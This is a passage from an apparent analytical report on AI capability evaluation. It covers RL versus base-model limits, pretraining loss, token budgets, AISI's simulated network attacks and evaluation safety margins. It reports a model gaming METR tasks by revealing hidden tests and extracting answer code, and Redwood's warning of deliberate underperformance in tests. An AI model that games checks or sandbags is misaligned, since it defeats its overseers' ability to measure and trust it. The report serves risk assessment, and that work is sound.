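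On the AIME 2024 competition, the trained 7-billion-weight model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, but their own data contain exceptions. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model never did. Three of the six training algorithms they tested matched or slightly beat the base model on the new Omni-MATH problems at 256 attempts. All six slightly beat it on MATH500, an easier benchmark where the base model already scored 96.2% and had very little room to improve.

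Even if the ceiling is real, it is far above the scores evaluators normally record. The trained models solved about a quarter of the new Omni-MATH problems in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% given 256 attempts. Better training could close much of that gap without adding any ability the base model lacks.

Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, did add ability. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. This counts as a fixed-base gain, but much of the new ability came from another company's larger base model. Anyone can try to improve a downloaded model this way if they can collect a stronger model's answers.

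### Lucky guesses

A high pass@*k* may partly reflect guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get about 64% of problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model could therefore seem to catch up without finding any valid solutions.

Yue and colleagues checked the models' reasoning by hand for lucky guesses. On the school-level benchmark GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 and did so for 23. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid reasoning for five of the seven hardest problems the base model solved, with one more unclear, and for four of the trained model's six. Guessing evidently doesn't explain all the correct answers,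 but the AIME samples are tiny.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues, also in 2025, applied a stricter measure to many more answers. They gave credit only if a second AI model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. On AIME, a trained 32-billion-weight model then stayed ahead of its base however many attempts each had. However, the grading model makes mistakes. Guessing also doesn't help on programming problems, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, so the objection weakens the case for a ceiling more in competition mathematics than in programming.

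### Longer training and unfamiliar problems

Yue and colleagues studied short training runs, which left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tested longer training in *ProRL*, also from 2025. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. To keep its answers varied, they penalised the model for moving too far from a reference version of itself and periodically updated that reference.

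In *ProRL*, the starting model failed some logic puzzles however many attempts it had, while the trained model solved them almost every time. With many attempts allowed, training helped most where the starting model had been weakest. On several mathematics benchmarks, where it had been strong, pass@128 stayed level or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Some of the early failures on puzzles may have come from unfamiliar formats rather than missing ability. The starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the results show that reinforcement learning can go beyond the model it starts from, but not necessarily beyond the pretrained base.

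Other results point the same way but are harder to interpret. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights stayed well ahead of their base models, while a 1.5-billion-weight model's lead shrank as the number of attempts increased. But the comparison stopped at 16 attempts, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed far more than that to catch up. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a training method for its model MAI-Thinking-1 that is meant to give log-linear gains over many thousands of steps, so that each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The training curves are good evidence that progress did not stall early, but they show success on single attempts, which could keep rising for a long time while the model remained below its base model's pass@*k*.

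### New skills from old ones

In experiments on public benchmarks, nobody knows exactly what the base model was pretrained on. Two studies avoided this problem by using invented material.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. They taught a Llama model to apply each function separately, then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to do this with functions it had not practised together, and improved on chains longer than any in its training. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor supervised fine-tuning on the combined problems produced this ability. The skill transferred to a different kind of task, but only if the model had already learned that task's elementary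 steps.

Combining functions was a new skill, so this result is difficult to reconcile with a hard ceiling. It fits a threshold well, because without the individual functions there would have been nothing to combine. It is also the closest parallel in AI training to a layered burst, since the new ability combined parts learned in an earlier stage of training.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue controlled the pretraining by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range made single attempts more reliable but hardly changed pass@128. Reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems, of 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 substantially. The models solved too few problems far beyond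 the pretraining range to learn from them.

They found a similar pattern when they moved familiar arithmetic into a new setting, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning failed if pretraining included almost no problems from the new setting, but worked well if they made up as little as 1% of the data. The models had only about 100 million weights, and the world described in the problems was extremely simple, so the 1% figure is unlikely to carry over to large models.

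These results explain much of the disagreement, because the apparent ceiling depends largely on which problems researchers use for training and testing. Yue and colleagues mostly tested math problems that the Qwen models could nearly always solve given enough attempts, so there were few left for reinforcement learning to make solvable. *ProRL* found that training extended the range of solvable problems most on puzzles where the starting model was weak.

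### Why training needs something to reward

The arithmetic of rewards explains where a threshold comes from. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Yue and colleagues used groups of eight attempts and 128 problems per step, or 1,024 attempts in total. If every problem were equally hard, the model would earn rewards at these rates:

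| Success per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Successes per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 51 |
| 1% | 8% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 1 in about 1,000 steps |

In the bottom row, a run of 450 steps would probably produce no successes. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards become especially scarce when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

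The threshold is not fixed, since a developer with a thousand times as much computation could start from a much lower success rate. Training on easier problems can also bring a model to the point where it sometimes solves hard ones. Similarly, the digital organisms evolved EQU only in populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions. So an evaluator who sees a model fail a dangerous task a thousand times can infer that training directly on that task would be slow, but the model may still be able to learn it through a series of easier tasks.

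Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) looked for what a base model needs before training helps. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, they trained two models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With the same reinforcement learning, Qwen's score rose to about 60%, while Llama's levelled off at about 30%.

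The researchers traced the difference to four habits. Qwen already tended to check its results, abandon failing approaches, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. Llama rarely did any of this. After fine-tuning on a small number of examples that demonstrated the habits, Llama gained about as much from reinforcement learning as Qwen had. The examples worked even when their final answers were wrong, but examples padded with meaningless text did not produce the same gain. More pretraining on mathematical text rich in these habits also let Llama catch up.

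A little fine-tuning got Llama past the 30% plateau it had reached in the first experiment, so the base had been missing something that post-training could easily supply. This is evidence for a threshold. It also suggests that a flat training curve is a poor guide to what the same base could do after different preparation. The experiment covers one game and two small models, but it is enough to refute the general rule that a plateau marks the limit of the base.

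### Equal bases, unequal models

Outside researchers mostly cannot sample from the leading companies' base models, so nobody has published a comparison like Yue and colleagues' for the strongest systems of 2026. The companies have released pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the base model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token.

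Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on his company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
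| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost equal bases by this measure, yet o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better base but scored 12 points less than o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for what a model can do but no maximum.

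If OpenAI's base models put a hard limit on what later training can add, almost three years of work did not reach it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning.

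Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models improve without a better base. He took 19 openly released reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, measured the loss of their bases, and fitted a formula that predicts the capability score from that loss and the release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points more. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress (with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%) would have happened with no improvement in the base. The release date stands for everything else that changed, including distillation from stronger models and longer reasoning at run time. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies.

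The base model still matters. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, probably partly because of its better base. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Pachocki also reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, after three years of post-training on bases with a loss of around 0.9 had not produced such results. This looks like a threshold, but the newer models also had more reinforcement learning and far more computation at run time, so the better base may not fully explain the results. Such a threshold would also be hard to use in advance. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

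Forecasters disagree about how much further post-training could go without a better base model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is unclear whether post-training needs better bases to keep advancing. They think existing bases may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. No one has tested this experimentally. A developer would have to keep post-training the same strong base for years, and companies have little reason to do that when they can build a better one.

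### The slow layer speeds up

OpenAI's data up to early 2026 support the second premise, that the base is slow to replace, but later data contradict it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI base models, all tested on the same unpublished code from the company. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it would previously have fallen in more than five years.

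These drops are larger than they look because small improvements in each prediction multiply over a long text. A base model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about 3 million times the probability that one with a loss of 0.91 does.

The acceleration may be a one-time jump from delayed progress. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary progress had built up unused and then arrived together with the gains from a large stock of new chips. The base model would then have had an overhang of its own, and the rate of improvement should fall again once OpenAI has used it up.

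It could also be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on code and newer models train on more code. Ivanov's open models ranked much the same on code, web pages and other text, which makes the extra code less likely to be the main explanation. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Anthropic's figures are some evidence that the change is real. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a sharp drop in loss for an internal Anthropic model from November. The two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's models also took less computation to train than outsiders had assumed. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than three times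 the figure Meta reported for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Better methods evidently account for much of the improvement, and a company can adopt them faster than it can build a data centre.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why loss improved faster than its trend in 2026 while two broad capability indexes did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a base model can get better at predicting the next token without making equally good use of a long chain of reasoning. If this is right, faster improvement in the base model would bring a delayed or partial gain in capability until post-training catches up.

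Pretraining is still the most expensive layer to replace, and a large run takes months. But the base no longer changes slowly compared with what is built on it. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated OpenAI's March model from GPT-6.2 Astra, and Pachocki thinks a rush of further advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A measurement of base-level competence may therefore be out of date for a company's newest product within half a year, though it stays valid for a model whose weights are already public, at least until someone retrains it.

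## What a capability test can and cannot rule out

An agent that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. The model may lack the skill, but the run may also have ended too early, the scaffold may have mishandled a command, or the agent may have been unlucky.

A model is capable of a task if some scaffold, prompt and budget would let it succeed. One success therefore shows that the model is capable, while a failure rules out only the set-up tested. According to the fifth premise, a test in one scaffold can understate what the model will later do, but only by as much as its base-level competence allows. Evaluators need evidence beyond the failed test to establish that limit.

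Luck is the easiest factor to quantify. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent fails *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after *n* failures:

| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | practically 100% |
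| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

METR usually runs each task six times, which is enough to estimate an average over many tasks but gives little information about any one of them. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't correct flaws in the test setup. For example, some scaffolds ended the run when GPT-6 Astra asked for help with a CAPTCHA, and the same failure might have recurred even in a thousand runs.

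A success also needs checking, because the model may not have done the intended task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. These runs are good evidence that Sol could find and exploit flaws in a computer system, but not that it could do the software tasks. Redwood Research also warns that a model may deliberately underperform in a test without disclosing it.

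### Old models and missing details

Readers can interpret a failure only if they know which model and set-up produced it. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor found that academic papers often leave this out. Among 112,303 records, they identified 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks, for example in medicine, law or programming. They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare each paper's best model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

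The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap grew by about four points a year. Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text gave the date of the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so there is a lag either way, but its size is uncertain. These papers may have used newer models, or the estimated dates for the rest may be too late.

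Many papers also omitted the settings. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

Several small shortfalls in a test can combine into a large one. Suppose a test falls short in nine ways, such as using an older model, no tools and a poor prompt, and each shortfall preserves 90% of the achievable performance. If the effects are independent, the test records only 39% of the achievable performance. At 95% each, it records 63%. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real shortfalls interact and can partly compensate for one another. They also didn't repeat any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the published failures would be successes with a current model.

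This lag matters less for dangerous-capability evaluations, because they usually test the newest models. But evaluators still have to decide how much computation a model may use, and that choice can greatly change the result.

### More tokens for the same model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, has studied this effect in cybersecurity. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

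Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, at about 5.4 points each. If the pattern continued, the model would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens.

With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker with one target could easily afford that. Evaluators pay more in total because they must run many tasks several times each, but a budget of 2 million tokens is still hard to justify for a test meant to rule out serious harm.

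AISI researchers then looked at other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and cybersecurity. The models ran in a plain ReAct scaffold that replaced old parts of the prompt with summaries, and they could submit up to 999 answers on the non-cyber benchmarks. In one version of the experiment, they received feedback on whether each answer was right, while in the other they received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

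Repeated submission helped on every benchmark where its effect was analysed. Larger budgets helped substantially on difficult mathematics and command-line tasks, but much less on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Telling a model whether its answer is right is equivalent to giving it a perfect checker. An intruder may have such a checker, but someone who wants medical advice rarely does, so the results with feedback are more realistic for cyberattacks than for medicine.

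Token limits affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that would take a skilled person ten times as long. For example, an expert would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have made every model look incapable.

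At 80% reliability, AISI's cyber time horizon for the best models rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months as new models appeared. At that rate, the sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings, equals about 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is approximate because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

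Newer models also gain more from extra tokens. Over the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months under the smaller limit, they would double about every three months under the larger one. Evaluators who keep a low limit to compare models over time will therefore underestimate both the current level of capability and the pace of progress.

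These gains eventually diminish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance stops rising beyond some number of tokens, and that models with more training computation score higher at any token budget. Matching a model's performance with a tenth of the training computation takes about 25 times as much computation at run time. This is evidence that the limit depends on the model, but evaluators can't assume that their budget has reached it. In AISI's tests of complete attacks, performance would probably have kept rising beyond 100 million tokens.

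### New models on a harder network

AISI's latest results show a jump that came mainly from the model. By April 2026, one model had completed The Last Ones, so the institute built harder simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of them, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps and took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Three OpenAI models then attempted it without human help:

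| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that all three models faced the network with their cyber safeguards disabled. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen no successes and had little reason to expect the next generation to succeed in every completed run.

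Changing the model was enough to go from never succeeding to succeeding every time. But a new generation can differ from the previous one in both pretraining and post-training, so these results don't show which was responsible. They also don't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol could succeed with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

The improvement looks more gradual on tests that contain many separate tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on the company's own tests. The average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% to 59%. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. The older model's partial success on these tests was a better warning of the improvement than its score of zero on Zero Energy. But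 59% on CyScenarioBench would not have led anyone to predict 11 successes out of 11 on a hardened network.

The successes also have limits as evidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. The result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over this network from that starting point, with its safeguards off. A real company might detect and stop the same attack, especially since it lasted 15 hours.

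Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said, with suitable caution, that based on preliminary tests it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability defined in the company's safety framework. One way to reach this level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. AISI later said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

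In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one simulated network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts but had not solved a second, Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that this failure did not necessarily show a lack of ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six could easily be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A finding that "Mythos Preview" could not complete Cooling Tower would have become false even though the model kept the same name.

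The results differ in what caused the gain:

| Result | What changed | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, from no successes to success in every completed run | Model generation | New weights, possibly a new base |
| Cooling Tower, first completions | Checkpoint of the same named model | New weights, probably on the same base |
| The Last Ones, completed only with at least 30 million tokens | Token budget | Fixed-model |
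| Cyber time horizon, from about 2 hours to 14 | Token budget | Fixed-model |

### The dispute over unused ability

AI safety researchers disagree about how large the overhang in existing models is, and some think evaluators consistently underestimate it. To rule out a danger, an evaluator has to do better than today's engineers and anticipate what many more engineers will discover over the next two, five or ten years. A small team with a few weeks to test a model is unlikely to manage that.

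They also point out that companies have put far more work into scaffolds for coding agents than into ones for running a shop or controlling a web browser, because coding agents earn them a great deal. When a model keeps losing track of its goal in a simulated business, it may be because few people have tried to fix the problem. A model could fail at a dangerous task with no commercial market for the same reason.

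Sceptics reply that evaluators' work on scaffolds has gained little. METR's scaffold work in 2024 improved performance much less than OpenAI's post-training had. Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% on SWE-bench Verified with little more than a command line, and about 74% with a fuller set-up. If waiting a few months for a better-trained model brings a larger gain than all this work, later scaffolds probably won't transform the old model either.

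Reasoning models changed some sceptics' minds about post-training. They showed that existing base models had a large overhang, meaning that these models could reason much better than anyone had previously got them to. These sceptics still doubt that scaffolds could unlock a comparable gain. Some think the overhang has since shrunk, because companies have used reinforcement learning to bring out the abilities that are easiest to reach.

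One suggested way to limit how much untapped ability a model could have is to assume that, with enough effort, it could do as well on messier tasks as on those companies train for heavily, such as programming with automatic tests. A model with a 12-hour horizon in programming would then be assumed able to do 12-hour tasks in other fields. For most fields, this estimate deliberately errs on the high side. It fails if the model is unusually good at something nobody has trained or tested, or if the programming score itself is too low.

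A sceptical estimate is that using much more compute at run time gains 6 to 12 months of progress. AISI's figures for cyber tasks imply about 13 months, so the two sides are closer on this point than they seem.

The sceptics have the better evidence on programming scaffolds, since many teams have looked for large gains and mostly found small ones over a competent baseline. That record is a poor guide to fields where few people have looked. Even one of the sceptics thinks a moderate effort could plausibly get much more help with biological weapons from existing models, which would make openly released models more dangerous than they appear.

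### Predicting from simpler skills

Evaluators could test for the skills that make scaffolds work, such as following a plan, using a tool or noticing a mistake. They would then not have to guess what future scaffolds will look like. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued for this approach in 2023.

The arithmetic of checked retries supports this approach, because an agent's reliability at single steps largely determines how much the scaffold helps. Evaluators could predict the result without building the scaffold if they knew that reliability, how many steps the task involves, how well someone could check those steps and how many attempts an attacker could make.

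Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto tried to make such predictions statistically in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of dozens of public models on standard benchmarks and found that a few underlying numbers captured most of the differences between models. They then used weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating these numbers to performance on a harder task, and extended the curve to stronger models. The method predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests that involved no agent. It could also predict how much models would gain from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

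Those predictions date from before reasoning models became common. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used a related method to forecast agent benchmark scores for a period that has since passed. They used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's preferences between two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. They had checked several such methods on 38 older models by hiding the later results.

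The forecast for January 2026 was 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best one. Claude Opus 4 had already passed the simple-scaffold forecast by mid-2025, scoring 67% with a minimal scaffold. The 87% forecast was somewhat too high, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, according to a published result that *Frontier Lag* cites. The comparison is loose because the scaffolds differed from those in the forecast. But the forecast implied a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds, while the gap for Claude Opus 4 was about seven points.

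Post-training had probably given models some of the abilities that scaffolds used to provide. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative because it left out recent advances in run-time computation. An evaluator who relied on the forecast would have overestimated the danger from better scaffolds and underestimated that from better models.

AISI's forecasts for cyber tasks were also too low. In November 2025, it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

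Predicting performance on a single dangerous task is even harder. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark, even as average scores rose. Lower-level competence is a useful guide to the general level of risk, but it can't establish that a model is unable to carry out a particular attack, especially when the model already performs most of the necessary steps.

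### When a failed test limits risk

Redwood Research describes conditions under which a model's failure on a test can be informative. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that gives an upper limit on how badly particular models could score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.

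The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer chooses the measure of risk.
2. It constructs a test task that resembles the dangerous one or includes easier parts of it.
3. It tries to get the best possible performance from the model on that task.
4. It uses the result to estimate the limit on the real risk.

If the danger comes from human misuse, a red team takes the place of the attackers in the third step. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors representing lone terrorists. The team is larger and probably more skilled than the terrorists it represents, and it can read the same published research on scaffolds and fine-tuning. If this team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

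This argument only requires the testers to do at least as well as the people they stand in for, not to find the best possible scaffold. The comparison has to include money as well as skill, since AISI's results show how much a larger token budget can add. The argument would fail if the attacker were a government with thousands of programmers or, before long, a small group with thousands of AI agents.

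The test's result also depends on how the red team trains the model. A common method is to fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of a task, but the model may do better with a strategy no human would use. Redwood points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training them to imitate the experts could therefore conceal some of their ability. Reinforcement learning can find other strategies if the developer can reliably reward good results.

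Even a good evaluation covers a model only while the model and its surroundings stay the same. Redwood therefore proposes that the developer repeat the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve. This can work while the weights remain on secure servers. Customers can build new scaffolds around a hosted model, but the developer can test those too and restrict access if the model becomes too dangerous. Each test's upper bound on capability then needs to hold only until the next test, although a sudden gain could still cause harm in between.

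Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released or stolen. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and try each new scaffold as it appears. Redwood says a developer probably can't assemble a red team that represents the entire machine-learning research community. The original developer can still test its own copy and warn people about what it finds.

In AISI's 2025 tests, the best open-weight models trailed the leading models in cyber capability by 6 to 10 months, and AISI has since measured smaller gaps. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps. If they do, within a year anyone could download models with abilities that developers now control on their own servers.

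For such weights, evaluators would need a forecast that holds for as long as people keep using and retraining the model. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for simple scaffolds was 13 points too low within a few months.

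## Safety margins and retesting in company policies and law

Forecasts of what a model will be able to do are often wrong, so a cautious developer acts before a test score reaches the dangerous level. The gap between the score that triggers action and the dangerous level is called a safety margin. Its proper size depends mostly on how much the model could gain before the next test.

### A margin in numbers

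Suppose a company decides that a model with a cyber time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous without strong safeguards. The company measures its model's horizon at 10 hours and plans to test again in six months. Until then, engineers and customers will build better scaffolds around the model and give it more tokens. If these changes could multiply the horizon by *g*, the company should set its alert level at 40/*g* hours and act as soon as a test result exceeds it.

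| Assumed gain before the next test | Alert level | What the 10-hour model could reach | Action now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth doubling every six months, retest in six months | 20 hours | 20 hours | None |
| Same trend, retest in three months | 28 hours | 14 hours | None |
| Sevenfold jump | 5.7 hours | 70 hours | Strong safeguards before release |

A sevenfold gain is about what AISI measured when it raised the token budget for cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million.

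Testing a model more often lets a company use a smaller safety margin for gradual improvement, because the model improves less between tests. The margin still has to cover the full size of a sudden jump in capability, which can happen the day after a test.

The test may also have understated what the model could already do. If better elicitation would have doubled the score, the alert level on the smooth trend falls from 20 hours to 10, the score the test recorded.

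### METR's six-month forecast

METR applied similar reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It wanted to know whether any model OpenAI might develop over the next six months could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or could acquire and defend the resources to run without human control. The calculation went as follows:

1. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
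2. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates.
3. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release.
4. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026, which was 13 hours 25 minutes.

METR thought that most other calculations would give less than 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger. Its worst case was five times the measured horizon. A doubling time of seven months would have raised the horizon to only about five hours.

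METR also checked whether it had underestimated the model. The model did worse with the Codex scaffold than with METR's own, and its estimated horizon with Codex was less than an hour. Extra tokens beyond 5 million per attempt helped little. The estimate depended more on the scoring rules. When METR counted successful cheating as success and left out seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, and the top of the interval reached 17.4 hours.

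The forecast assumed that the trend would hold. METR said it could not rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computation. The forecast also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which METR did not verify, that the company had shared every technique it knew of that would drastically improve performance.

By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, close to the worst case METR had forecast for two months later, in April. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, and METR measured Opus 4.6 on a newer set of tasks, so this is not a direct test of the forecast.

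A forecast for a model with a fixed base must separate the effects of later enhancements from those of new pretraining. Researchers working with SaferAI, which develops AI risk assessments, tried to do this by extending Davidson and colleagues' survey. They estimated how the compute-equivalent gain from enhancements grows over time, but concluded that the data were insufficient. Many of their inputs were guesses, and they had to assume an "average task", which nobody has defined well.

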